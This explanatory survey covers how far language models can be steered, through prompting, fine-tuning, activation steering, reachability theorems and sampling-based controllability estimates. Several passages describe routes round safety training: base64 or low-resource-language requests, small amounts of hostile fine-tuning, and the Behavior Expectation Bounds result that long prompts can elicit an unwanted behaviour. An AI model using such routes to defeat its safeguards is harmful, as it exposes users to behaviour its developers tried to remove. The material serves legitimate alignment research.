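# Limits on steering language models: when a desired behaviour may be out of reach, and whether that can be known in advance

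## What steering is, and what it means for a behaviour to be out of reach

Steering a language model means trying to make it behave in a chosen way. People steer by writing instructions, by training the model further, or by changing the numbers inside it while it runs. Most of them assume that the behaviour they want is achievable, and that a failure calls for a better prompt or more training data. Researchers have only recently begun to test that assumption. Their results are hard to compare, partly because "the model can't do this" can mean several different things.

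A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. After "Once upon a", nearly all the probability goes to "time". To generate text, software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. One prompt can therefore lead to many different texts, and the probability of each continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Strictly speaking, a model's "behaviour" is a distribution over texts.

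A model's support is the set of outputs to which it gives a probability above zero. In theory, the support of most models includes every possible text, because the last step of the calculation gives every token some probability. Being in the support is therefore a poor guide to what a user will see. Any particular long story is extremely improbable, including one the model has just written, so the chance of seeing a behaviour depends on the combined probability of all the texts that show it. If all formal stories together had a probability of one in 10^50, nobody would ever see one.

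These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a huge body of text (pretraining), then train it further in one or more steps. Here, "base model" means the model before whichever training step is under discussion.

### Four ways of steering

Prompting changes only the text that the model continues, not its weights. A user who types "write a formal story" makes a formal story more likely. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* that prompting lacks precise control over the strength of the effect. A user can't make a story ten per cent more formal, or control how much difference words like "slightly" or "much" make.

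Fine-tuning means training a model further on chosen examples, such as a few hundred stories of the kind the developer wants. For each story, software calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the story's probability. These rates of change form the gradient. The software then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that makes the story more probable. After many rounds, the model produces similar stories without a special prompt. A variant called LoRA uses fewer computing resources by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones.

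Reward training, a form of reinforcement learning, needs no example stories. The model generates attempts, a reward function scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. The reward function can be a simple program, such as one that computes a formality score, or a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. An output that never appears among the attempts cannot receive a reward, so training can reach it only by rewarding other outputs that do appear.

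Activation steering changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes layer by layer as it processes a text. In the simplest recipe, a researcher runs the model on formal and on informal texts, averages the activations at one layer for each group, and subtracts one average from the other to get a vector v. While the model generates text, software replaces the activations h at that layer with h + αv. The number α sets the strength of the steering, a control that prompting lacks, and the model's weights do not change. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for every method it compares. The recipe assumes that the property in question corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, which is false for some properties.

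KL divergence measures how much training has changed a model. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one, averaged over the new model's outputs. If a base model opens its stories with "Once" half of the time, and after training it does so 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the base model had used that opening in only one story in a hundred, reaching the same 90% would give a divergence of about 3.8. If it had never used it, the divergence would be infinite. Developers often subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward to keep the model close to where it started, so making a behaviour common incurs a larger penalty when the base model rarely showed it.

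### Five things that "unattainable" can mean

A teacher who wants a story of medium formality needs a way to measure formality and a margin of error to judge whether she got one. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar test. It uses a small neural network to score formality from 0 to 1 and accepts a margin of 0.1, so "medium" means 0.4 to 0.6. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a formula based on parts of speech. The same story can count as medium under only one of these measures, so any claim about what is attainable depends on the measure used.

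The strongest claim she might hear is that no setting of the model's weights produces the behaviour, whatever the prompt. This is false for her story, because she could write one herself and fine-tune a model until it reproduces the text word for word. But a counting argument shows that some behaviours are out of reach in this sense. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^15 different three-token prompts, and so 2 to the power of 10^15 ways of assigning a yes or a no to each. A model with eight billion weights of 16 bits each has at most 2 to the power of 1.3 × 10^11 settings, so nearly all of those assignments can't be produced by any setting. The argument doesn't identify any of these unreachable assignments, and the behaviours people ask for are probably much easier to produce than a typical assignment.

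A weaker claim is that, with the weights fixed, no input makes this particular model produce the behaviour. The reachable set is the set of outputs that allowed inputs can produce from a given starting point, and the claim is that the target lies outside it. Cheng and colleagues report checking that some input reaches the formality values they request, including by hand at the two ends of the scale. The reachable set depends on which inputs are allowed. If the teacher may paste in a finished story and ask the model to repeat it, almost any short text becomes reachable, but this doesn't help her because she already has the story.

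A still weaker claim is that a given method does not find the behaviour within a stated budget, such as five rounds of feedback or a thousand training examples. Most experiments that end in failure show only this. A first result can greatly understate what a model can do. In the survey *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) report that GPT-4's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 53.9% to 84.3% once researchers used special prompts and let the model run code. They point out that nobody can guarantee that a particular prompt is the best one for a task, so an eleventh prompt may get the teacher her story even after ten have failed.

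Sometimes the behaviour appears, but only with side effects, which are changes nobody asked for. The story comes out at 0.5, but it is also twice as long, or full of words the pupils don't know. Whether that counts as success depends on what else she meant to hold fixed, which people seldom write down. Chang and colleagues make it explicit by treating a text as a point whose coordinates include formality, reading difficulty and length. A request is then an arrow from the old text to the desired one. Error along the arrow is miscalibration, meaning too much or too little of what the user asked for, and error at right angles to it is a side effect.

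The remaining possibility is that the behaviour occurs sometimes but not reliably. One story in five may fall within the intended range while the rest come out stiff or chatty, or the request may work after one kind of opening and fail after another. Studies of activation steering often find this. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built steering vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven moved the model in the intended direction on average, but each often moved it the wrong way on individual inputs.

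A single medium-formality story refutes both the claim about all weights and the claim about all inputs, but it is not evidence about side effects or reliability. A failed search supports only the claim about method and budget. Concluding that no input works requires a proof, or at least an argument that the search covered enough of the possibilities.

### Why people assume that steering will work

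Everyday use encourages the assumption because training prepares chatbots for ordinary requests, such as a story in the voice of a pirate. Many benchmarks also favour common requests, Chang and colleagues observe, because they draw on past chats and text from the web, where "more formal and longer" is a frequent request and "more formal but shorter" is a rare one. A model can do well on such a benchmark and still handle the rare combinations poorly. Failure does little to correct the assumption, because there is always another prompt or training run to try.

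Cheng and colleagues break the assumption into three premises which, they argue, steering methods rely on without checking:

- Reachability: from a given starting point, some input produces the desired output.
- Universal controllability: the desired output is reachable from any starting point.
- Calibration: the output varies with the request, so that it is, in their words, "a direct function of the control variable".

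For the teacher, reachability means that after a plain "Hello", some request gets her a story with a formality of 0.5. Universal controllability means that some request also gets her one after twenty messages of slang or a pasted legal contract. The controllable set contains the outputs that can be reached from all or nearly all starting points. Calibration means that a request for 0.6 yields a slightly more formal story than a request for 0.5.

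Universal controllability includes reachability, but calibration can fail even when both hold. Suppose a user types a number to set how formal a story should be, and the model ignores it and picks a level at random from the whole scale. With enough attempts, the model will produce every level of formality from every opening, even though the number has no effect. In experiments on small open models, Cheng and colleagues found that even reachability and controllability were fragile.

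### How research practice hides failures

Published results make steering look easier than it is, and the simplest reason is that researchers tend to report the best result. If a model writes a story of medium formality on one attempt in five, ten attempts will include at least one success 89% of the time. A test that scores the best of ten outputs therefore reports 89%, while a teacher who asks once succeeds 20% of the time. The best-of-ten score shows whether the model can produce such a story, but it overstates the teacher's chance of getting one from a single request.

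The same thing happens with settings. In activation steering, the researcher chooses the layer and the strength, and if they try fifty combinations and report the winner, the score is effectively the best of fifty attempts. Ding and colleagues guard against this by choosing the strength once, on separate data, and keeping it fixed. Under that rule, the popular technique contrastive activation addition raised accuracy on a multiple-choice test about hallucination from 0.58 to 0.84 in the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, but accuracy stayed at 0.58 in the 13-billion-parameter version. Rewording the context with a role instruction then cut a related score in the smaller model from 0.78 to 0.67. Ding and colleagues call this problem "illusory controllability".

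The choice of which models to test can exaggerate a method's benefits just as much. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) retested three methods on up to 36 models, where the original studies had covered a handful. One of the three, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual by favouring tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last. The original DoLa study reported results only for the first Llama family. In the retest, DoLa raised the 7-billion-weight model of that family from 0.26 to 0.32 on a test of truthful answering. Llama 3 8B stayed at 0.32, and Qwen 2 72B fell from 0.44 to 0.39. These scores use the best settings found for each model, which favours DoLa. *Steering off Course* also traced part of the originally reported gain to a missing step in the scoring. On a second measure, correcting this lowered the Llama score with DoLa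 from 0.64 to 0.52, compared with 0.41 without DoLa.

The choice of target behaviour raises the same problem. The first work on contrastive activation addition successfully steered several behaviours, and Tan and colleagues (2024) tested a much broader range in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. According to *A sober look at steering vectors for LLMs*, a post that summarises this paper and related work by the same researchers, many of the added behaviours could not be steered at any layer or strength, and some moved in the opposite direction. The post also says that most new methods are tested on datasets made for the purpose, often with multiple-choice questions instead of free writing, and that researchers present striking demonstrations in place of measurements. It asks researchers to look for and report cases where their methods fail.

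Side effects are even easier to miss, because a test detects only the ones it measures. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods on two small Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Some recent activation methods beat a prompt on AxBench, an earlier benchmark that checks for side effects only in fluency and instruction following. Yang and colleagues combined eleven measures of side effects, including knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to misuse. By this broader measure, any activation method that got more of the target concept into the text than a prompt also did more damage elsewhere. For methods with adjustable strength, increasing it generally increased both the effect and the damage. The AxBench scores alone would not have revealed this trade-off. How much the damage matters depends on the weights given to the eleven measures, which Yang and colleagues set equal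 by default, and two small models from one family are limited evidence.

Selective testing would do less harm if anyone could predict which targets suit which method. For steering vectors, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls predicting steerability from a description of the behaviour "a long-term aspiration".

### Two views of what training can do

Two general pictures of training underlie many disagreements about particular cases. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope gave a confident version of the first in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", which Steven Byrnes's reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, quotes at length. They argue that parents and teachers have to influence a child's brain from outside, with examples, rewards and punishments, whereas anyone who could observe and modify the whole brain could calculate which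 changes to its connections would produce a desired behaviour. Developers are in that position with a neural network, because they can read every weight, adjust all of them by gradient descent, and rerun an experiment from an identical starting state as often as they like. For steering, this suggests that training can push a network towards almost any behaviour for which someone can write down a score.

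Byrnes agrees about the access, but objects that the essay's evidence comes from current language models and that its argument would not carry over to an AI that learns differently, such as one that keeps updating its weights as it works. Belrose replied in the comments that the argument holds wherever developers align a system by optimising its internals directly.

A more pressing difficulty for steering is that a written score covers a finite set of examples, and many different behaviours fit those examples equally well. For example, Anwar and colleagues describe how safety fine-tuning, which developers do mostly in English, carries over to many other languages but can fail on languages with little text online and on requests in base64, a simple encoding of text as letters and digits.

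Later experiments partly support the optimistic view. Chang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model with a reward that fell as the rewritten text moved away from the requested formality and reading difficulty. Steering improved, but side effects remained, even though the reward penalised them. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, LoRA training on the smaller Gemma model raised the presence of the target concept by 1.08 points on a two-point scale, slightly more than the 0.96 points from a prompt. It also lowered the relevance of the answers by 0.30 points, while the prompt lowered it by 0.11. Gradient training improved the measured behaviour in both studies, but neither shows that the side effects can't be reduced further. Each tested particular training set-ups on small models, and a longer run or a better reward might do more.

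The opposing view is that fine-tuning mostly reweights what the model learned in pretraining. In a 2024 review, Anwar and colleagues report that several research groups had proposed that fine-tuning adds only a "thin wrapper" around existing capabilities. One comparison of models before and after fine-tuning found that it shifted the probabilities of only a small fraction of tokens, largely those of safety disclaimers and conversational style, and that the difference shrank as the text went on. Skills that fine-tuning seemed to have erased came back after a little retraining or a well-chosen prompt, and a small amount of hostile fine-tuning could undo a model's safety training. However, another group found cases in which fine-tuning added capabilities that the base model lacked. Anwar and colleagues also caution that some of the work on why models retain old skills studied image models, or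 small and medium-sized language models trained for single tasks.

If the reweighting view is right, the base model's own outputs should largely predict what training can achieve. One result from Chang and colleagues fits this view. Their reward-trained model did about as well as picking the best of 128 attempts, which is roughly what we would expect if training had made the model's rare good answers common. But the model could also have learned something new that helped by a similar amount, and a single score cannot distinguish the two explanations. Researchers have since debated this mainly for reward training in mathematics and programming, with experiments supporting both sides.

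## Theorems and experiments on what some prompt can make a model do

Most users can steer a model only by prompting, so for them the question is whether any prompt produces the behaviour they want. Researchers first stated this question formally in 2023, and the theorems proved since then seem to conflict. According to some, a prompt can make a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, compute almost any function, but according to others it can only bring out what the model learned in training.

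### Prompting as a control problem

Control theory, a branch of engineering, studies how to bring a system, such as an aircraft, into a desired state by choosing its inputs. *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) applies it to chatbots. The state is the stretch of recent text that the model can take into account. Each step adds a token and drops the oldest one, and the user influences the state by typing. A sentence is reachable if the model can generate it from a given start. Nearly every sentence is reachable in this sense, but most have a negligible probability. The paper therefore calls a model controllable if every sentence is almost certainly reachable, meaning that some starting text leads the model to produce it with a probability close to one.

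They also restrict the targets to "meaningful" sentences, which they define as those that someone could assemble from pieces of text on the internet. This excludes most random strings of tokens, which vastly outnumber real sentences. They conclude that a well-trained chatbot is controllable for these targets.

Soatto and colleagues prove that a user can steer the end of a text anywhere if, with the rest of the context fixed, each choice of a single token leads to a different next token and every possible next token comes up. They only postulate that well-trained models have a similar one-to-one property for meanings, and they note that an exhaustive test would be impossible. At least one real model lacks the property for single tokens. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, prompted LLaMA-7B with each of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary and got only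 24,426 different continuations.

*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) gives definitions that are easier to test. It splits the input into a fixed text, which the user cannot change, and a control input of at most k tokens placed before it. The fixed text is the starting point, and the output must follow it immediately. The paper assumes that the software always picks the most probable token, so an output is either reachable or not. Strict controllability would require every output to be reachable from every fixed text.

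Nobody could check that for all texts, so k-ε controllability is defined statistically, over a collection of fixed texts that are each paired with a target output. A model is k-ε controllable if the fraction of targets that no prompt of up to k tokens can reach is at most ε. With k = 10 and ε = 0.03, prompts of ten tokens or fewer reach at least 97% of the targets. Cheng and colleagues, among others, later used sampling to extend this approach to whole dialogues.

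### A bound for one attention layer

Bhargava and colleagues also proved that some outputs of self-attention are out of reach. Self-attention is the only part of a transformer in which information moves between tokens. An attention layer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for each token. To find a token's output, it compares the token's query with all the keys, turns the results into positive weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values.

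Suppose we want the output at one position of the fixed text to equal a target vector. Without a prompt, the layer produces a different vector, which has a part along the target and a part of length r at right angles to it. The prompt has to cancel the part at right angles. Each prompt token can cancel at most γ of this length, because its value vector has a limited length and it can attract only limited attention compared with the fixed text. A prompt of k tokens can therefore cancel at most kγ, and the target is unreachable if r > kγ. For example, if r is 6 and γ is 0.5, no prompt of eleven tokens or fewer can work, but one of twelve might.

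The limit is γ = (e^a / g) × σ_v × M, with a = σ_q σ_k M M_x / √d. M and M_x are the lengths of the longest token vectors in the prompt and the fixed text, respectively. σ_v, σ_q and σ_k are the largest factors by which the layer's value, query and key matrices can stretch a vector. The keys have dimension d, and g is the total attention weight, before scaling, that the position gives to the fixed text. Anyone with the model's weights can calculate all of these without searching for a prompt.

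But the bound covers only a single layer, and a language model has dozens. A prompt that fails to cancel something in one layer also changes what the next layer receives, and many different final vectors lead to the same next token. Bhargava and colleagues leave extending the bound to a full transformer block as an open problem, so the theorem does not show that any particular word is impossible for a real model to produce.

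### How often a short prompt reaches a chosen token

Their experiments used the open models Llama-7b, Falcon-7b and Falcon-40b. The fixed texts came from Wikipedia articles. A program searched for prompts of up to ten tokens by repeatedly changing a candidate and keeping the changes that helped.

When the target was the article's actual next token, the program succeeded in over 97% of 5,000 cases with every model. This is the easiest test, since a good model already gives the true next token a high probability. Bhargava and colleagues then took 25 texts and tried to produce each of the 75 tokens that the model rated most probable after them. The program succeeded for at least 85% of these tokens with all three models. Finally, they drew targets evenly from the model's whole ranking of its vocabulary, so a typical target made no sense there. With Falcon-7b, the program succeeded for 46% of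 these targets.

A token's rank was a poor guide to how hard it was to reach. Among the evenly drawn targets that the program reached, unlikely tokens needed prompts about as long as likely ones did. Some of the least probable tokens in the vocabulary became the most probable after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. A low probability without a prompt is therefore weak evidence that no prompt will work, which rules out the easiest way to forecast reachability.

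The 54% of targets that the program missed may or may not be reachable. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, which allows about 10^48 prompts of ten tokens, and the program tried a tiny share of them. Each success concerns only a single token, and the search could use meaningless strings, so a high score does not show that a sensible instruction would produce a whole story of medium formality.

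A better search program might settle more of the failures, but probably not all of them. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved that deciding whether a suitable prompt exists is NP-complete if the prompt's length may grow only polynomially with the length of the answers. Proposed solutions to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The proof uses a logic puzzle to build a transformer for which any successful prompt must encode the puzzle's solution. The result holds even for a single question with a single required answer. However, it describes the worst case, and the proof's hard cases are transformers built for the purpose. Finding prompts for ordinary models may be much easier.

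### What a prompt can make a frozen model compute

Most prompts have to work for many inputs. "Translate into French" should produce the right answer for every sentence that follows, so it selects a function rather than a single output. Petrov and colleagues show by counting that there are too few prompts to select every function. With a vocabulary of ten tokens, there are 10^10 ways to assign a one-token answer to each one-token question, but only ten one-token prompts.

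Someone with access to the model's internals can get around this shortage. A transformer converts each token into a vector before processing it, and a soft prompt consists of vectors that need not correspond to any token. Training adjusts these vectors while the model's weights stay frozen. Prefix-tuning inserts trained vectors at every layer. Petrov and colleagues built a transformer in which one soft-prompt vector can select any of the 10^10 assignments. The vector lists the answer to each question, and the network looks up the relevant one.

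That network was designed to perform the lookup. For a model that someone else has already trained, Petrov and colleagues proved that a prefix cannot change the ratios of a layer's attention among the original tokens, as long as the layer's other inputs stay the same. Suppose one token gives 60% of its attention to "salad", 30% to "tomato" and 10% to "the". If a prefix takes half of the attention, the shares become 30%, 15% and 5%, still in the ratio 6:3:1. In general, a prefix that takes a share p of the attention changes the layer's output from t to (1 − p)t + pv, where v depends only on the prefix. Adding more prefix vectors lets v vary within a larger space but leaves the ratios the same, whereas full fine-tuning can change them.

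To illustrate the limit, they trained a small transformer to sort numbers in ascending order and then tried to make it sort in descending order. Fine-tuning succeeded, but prefix-tuning failed because the model's attention still went to the smallest numbers first. They concluded that prompts and prefixes can bring out or combine skills from pretraining but may be unable to teach a task that needs new attention patterns.

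*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) disputes part of this explanation. In its experiments, prefixes changed attention patterns considerably but still performed badly, so an inability to change attention could not be the reason. The two findings are compatible, because a prefix that takes most of the attention alters the overall pattern a great deal even if the ratios among the other tokens stay fixed. The same prefix vectors have to attract attention and also determine the direction in which they push the output, which both papers suggest is another cause of poor performance.

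In *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) proved that prefix-tuning a single attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, is enough to approximate any continuous function. This sounds like the opposite of the limit they had proved a year earlier. They also bounded the length of the prefix needed for a given precision. When the function maps whole sequences to sequences, the network has to be deeper for longer inputs, according to the review *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025).

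A later theorem helps explain how both results can be true. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, proved that a one-layer attention network with random, untrained weights can approximate any function in a broad class of continuous functions, given the right soft prompt. The prompt works as a table of sample inputs and the function's value at each. Given a new input, attention gives the most weight to the nearest samples, and the output is a weighted average of their values. Greater precision requires more resources, and Hsu and Lai calculate how prompt length, vector size and network width trade off against each other.

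Here the prompt contains the entire function, so it works even though it cannot change how the input's own tokens attend to each other. Training may not find such a prompt, however. In the prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined in 2023, attention was spread over the prefix in nearly the same way for every input, so those prefixes were not working as lookup tables.

Results about ordinary text prompts instead assume that the mathematician can choose the model's weights. Yu and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Qiu and colleagues that prompts are Turing complete, meaning that one specially constructed transformer can compute any function a computer can, given the right prompt. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) constructs an eight-layer transformer that can approximate continuous functions from short prompts if a special function replaces the usual one in its first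 layer. *In-Context Universal Approximation, Compositional Generalization, and Algorithm Emulation* (2026) describes a fixed transformer that runs the prompt as a program and can chain simple programs into longer ones.

These constructions prove that a transformer with frozen weights can act like a processor designed to run any software, but not that Llama or any other existing model does. (If a model did, the question of whether some prompt works might be undecidable, as a later section discusses.) *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that some sufficiently powerful transformer can approximate a broad class of functions through soft prompts. It also constructs, for a given one-layer transformer, a dataset of two examples sharing a token that the transformer cannot learn through any soft prompt.

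### Prompt length, and how far a prompt generalises

Some limits on text prompts remain even when one can design the transformer. Yu and colleagues proved that if the questions are known in advance and the answers have a maximum length, one can build a transformer that gives any desired set of answers when it receives the right prompt. Without a maximum length, there are sets of questions for which no transformer can give every possible set of answers if prompt length may grow only polynomially with answer length. As prompts get longer, the outputs for two of the questions become more alike, so the model cannot give very different answers to both.

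They prove something similar for individual prompts. Once a prompt is sufficiently longer than the answer, the model gives nearly the same answer to all questions that have the same length and end in the same token. The theorem guarantees that each model has such a threshold but does not give its value. People routinely get different answers to different questions about a long pasted document, so for current models the threshold is presumably well above everyday prompt lengths.

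A prompt much shorter than the answer barely changes the answer's probability per token, on average. The theorem compares predictions with and without the prompt at each point in the same answer. Halfway through a French answer, the French text so far already makes more French likely, so removing the instruction "Answer in French" changes little. Those three words can still determine the language of several pages, because a short prompt can decide how an answer begins, and the beginning can then determine the rest. The theorem rules out using short prompts to specify long, arbitrary texts, because there are fewer short prompts than long answers.

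Prompts of a length proportional to the answer avoid both problems, though Yu and colleagues prove this only for certain transformers and tasks.

They also calculated how many examples someone needs to test before trusting a prompt on new inputs. The number grows in proportion to the prompt's length. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a prompt of ten, their formula requires about 94,000 examples to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the success rate on new inputs is within ten percentage points of the rate in the test. The guarantee has to hold for every possible ten-token prompt, including one chosen because it happened to do well on those examples. Someone who writes one prompt and then tests it on fresh examples needs far fewer.

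### When the right prompt exists

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) treats a prompt as evidence about which task the model is facing. A model trained on text from many sources predicts best if it estimates which source the current text came from and updates that estimate with every token. An ideal model does this by following Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence.

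Genewein and colleagues tested the idea on coin flips. They trained small networks on sequences from coins whose probability of heads was chosen uniformly at random between 0 and 1. After h heads in n flips, the ideal prediction for the next flip is (h + 1)/(n + 2). A prompt can make such a network predict almost exactly as it should for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. For example, a prompt of 98 flips with 19 heads gives a prediction of 20/100, and a few more flips barely change it.

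The second target was a random choice between two coins, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 80%. No prompt produces the ideal predictions for this target. A long prompt concentrates the model's estimate around one value, and no sequence of flips can make the model expect either 20% or 80% while ruling out everything in between. Soft prompts also failed, although on the single coin a soft prompt of six vectors had done better than the best sequence of six flips. Fine-tuning the weights could achieve the target.

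In this idealised setting, it is possible to predict whether a suitable prompt exists. One does if the target is a single task to which pretraining gave some probability, but may not if the target mixes several tasks or requires behaviour unlike anything in the training distribution. For a large language model, nobody can write that distribution down, and Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say what would count as a new task. Their rule explains why prompting fails in some cases, but developers do not know enough to use it for prediction.

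### Behavior Expectation Bounds

Developers often want to be sure that no prompt produces a certain behaviour. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) argue in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that this assurance is often impossible. They also treat a prompt as evidence, in a framework they call Behavior Expectation Bounds.

In the framework, every sentence has a score between −1 and +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness. An insult might score −1 and a courteous reply +1. A model's behaviour is the average score of the sentences it generates.

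Next, Wolf and colleagues write the model's distribution over texts as a mixture of two components:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is the component that produces the unwanted behaviour, and P₊ is the component that produces good behaviour. α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt, and safety training might make it very small. The theorem requires α to be above zero and P₋ to keep producing the unwanted behaviour on average, whatever text comes before.

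A prompt x shifts the balance between the components. By Bayes' rule, the odds of P₋ against P₊ become α/(1 − α) multiplied by P₋(x)/P₊(x), so text that is more typical of P₋ raises them. The distinguishability β measures how fast this can happen. It is a lower bound on the KL divergence between the components per sentence, averaged over text that P₋ generates. Each such sentence multiplies the odds by at least e^β in a typical case. For a prompt of |x| sentences of this kind, the share of good responses is below

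1 / (1 + exp(β|x| − log(1/α)))

With β = 0.5 and α = 0.001, the bound on good responses falls to one half after about 14 sentences, since log(1000)/0.5 is 13.8. It is 87% after ten sentences and 4% after twenty. If training makes the bad component a thousand times rarer, reducing α to 0.000001, the bound reaches one half after about 28 sentences, only 14 more than before.

Some common safeguards also make the required prompt longer, but the result still holds. If the developer starts every conversation with a fixed instruction, the required length grows in proportion to the length of that instruction. In a dialogue, the model's own well-behaved replies count as evidence for P₊, so the user needs more text to outweigh them. If software generates n responses and keeps the best, the required length grows by log(n)/β. With β = 0.5, choosing the best of a hundred adds about nine sentences.

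The theorem limits the removal of behaviours, not their production. If the model contains a suitable component, some prompt makes that component dominate, whether the behaviour is courtesy or insults. A developer therefore can't guarantee that a behaviour never occurs just by making it rare. The theorem doesn't establish whether a prompt can produce a behaviour that no component shows.

The prompt lengths in the theorem are upper bounds, so shorter prompts may also work. This explains an apparent conflict with the experiments of Bhargava and colleagues, who found little relation between how unlikely a token was and how long a prompt was needed to produce it. The theorem's lengths come from text typical of the component, while a search can find unusual strings with a much stronger effect.

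### How well the theorem describes real models

Wolf and colleagues estimated their quantities on Llama 2 13B chat for the behaviour "agreeableness". No one can extract the components of a real model, so in place of P₋ they used a copy fine-tuned to show the opposite behaviour. They estimated β at about 20 per sentence, far higher than in the example above. They also estimated a halfway point of about three sentences from how the two models' predictions converged. The chat model's behaviour actually changed at close to that length. Across the behaviours they tested, log(1/α) was between 18 and 30, so α was roughly between one in a hundred million and one in ten trillion.

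β was about five times smaller for the model before its safety training. This led Wolf and colleagues to conjecture that training on human preferences makes unwanted behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish from the rest. These changes have opposite effects on how much text is needed to bring the behaviour out. If training cuts α from 0.001 to 0.000001 and also raises β from 0.5 to 2.5, the halfway point falls from 14 sentences to between five and six. The behaviour would almost never appear in ordinary use, but less text would bring it out. This remains a conjecture because the evidence covers only two behaviours and relies on estimates from a substitute component.

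A more basic objection is that the theorem's conclusion depends almost entirely on the mixture assumption. A model could ignore its prompt and make each sentence rude with a probability of 0.001, independently of the others. Rude sentences would always be possible and easy to tell from polite ones, but no prompt would make them more likely. The theorem does not apply to this model because it has no always-rude component with a fixed positive weight. Such a component would keep the probability that the first n sentences are all rude at or above its weight, but that probability is 0.001^n, which falls towards zero as n grows.

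In effect, the assumption is that the model behaves as if each text had one hidden author, either good or bad, and every sentence of the prompt were evidence about which. Given this, it is unsurprising that enough evidence for the bad author makes the model write like them. A model could break the assumption by ignoring part of the prompt or by switching back to good behaviour partway through a text.

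Wolf and colleagues answer this concern in part by pointing out that a language model learns from many sources, so we can always write its distribution as a mixture over sources and group these into a worse half and a better half. This doesn't establish the other two requirements, that the worse half stays bad after every prompt and that the halves remain distinguishable as the text grows. The argument is also weaker for a chatbot, whose later training rewards certain answers instead of teaching it to imitate a collection of documents. The experiment on Llama 2 suggests that the assumption was a reasonable approximation for that model and behaviour, but it doesn't rule out that a different kind of training could produce a model that violates it.

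Even where the assumption holds, the theorem covers only models whose weights stay fixed while they run. The conference slides for *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* suggest that methods such as activation steering might remedy the weakness. Soatto and colleagues argue that a developer could design the sampling process to turn the text away from undesirable states before it reaches them. Wolf and colleagues mention that a simpler measure, capping prompt length, could help in theory. But a developer could not use their formula to find a safe cap, because it gives a length at which some prompt is sure to work, not one below which every prompt fails.

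## Estimating from samples what a dialogue can reach

No one can use the theorems above to calculate whether a particular chatbot will write a story of medium formality. The obvious alternative is to hold many conversations with it and measure its outputs. Cheng and colleagues, most of whom work at Apple, calculated how many conversations this takes and published the method as an open-source toolkit. The method needs no access to the model's weights and assumes almost nothing about how the model works, but its conclusions depend heavily on the prompts the experimenter chooses.

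### A conversation as a control system

Soatto and colleagues had treated each new token as a step of the system. Here a step is a whole turn of dialogue. A conversation begins with a starting text x₀, such as a friendly greeting. The user then types an input u₀, say a request for a story that is 50% formal. The model φ replies with a text x₁, and a scoring function h turns the reply into a number, y₁ = h(x₁). If the number is wrong, the user types a correction u₁, and the conversation continues. In general,

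x_t = φ(x_{t−1}, …, x₀; u_{t−1}, …, u₀) and y_t = h(x_t)

The scoring function can be a neural network that rates formality or a one-line program that counts characters, as long as it always gives the same text the same score. The reachable set now contains values of y_t instead of texts, and the system is controllable over a range of values if it can reach every value in that range from any starting text.

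Taken literally, this is too strict for a continuous score. A model can write only finitely many texts of a given length, so the scores it can reach are separate points on the scale, and perhaps no story scores exactly 0.5. Some older engineering methods draw an interval around all the sampled values. If a model wrote only very casual and very stiff stories, that interval would wrongly include everything in between. Cheng and colleagues instead choose an error margin γ and divide the scale into N bins of width γ, so formality has ten bins when γ = 0.1. A property with only two values, such as "even or odd", needs no dividing.

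### How many dialogues one starting text needs

The experimenter chooses a probability distribution over inputs, such as requests for a formality level drawn uniformly from 0% to 100%. A program draws an input, runs the conversation for t turns, records the final score, and repeats this m times from the same starting text. Every value within γ of a recorded score counts as reached.

No finite number of conversations will reliably find a bin that comes up once in a billion. The experimenter therefore also chooses a threshold p and aims to find only the bins that receive at least a share p of the outcomes. One conversation misses such a bin with a probability of at most 1 − p, and m independent conversations all miss it with a probability of at most (1 − p)^m. There are at most N of these bins, so the chance of missing any of them is at most N(1 − p)^m. Requiring this to be no larger than a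 tolerated error δ gives the first bound:

m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

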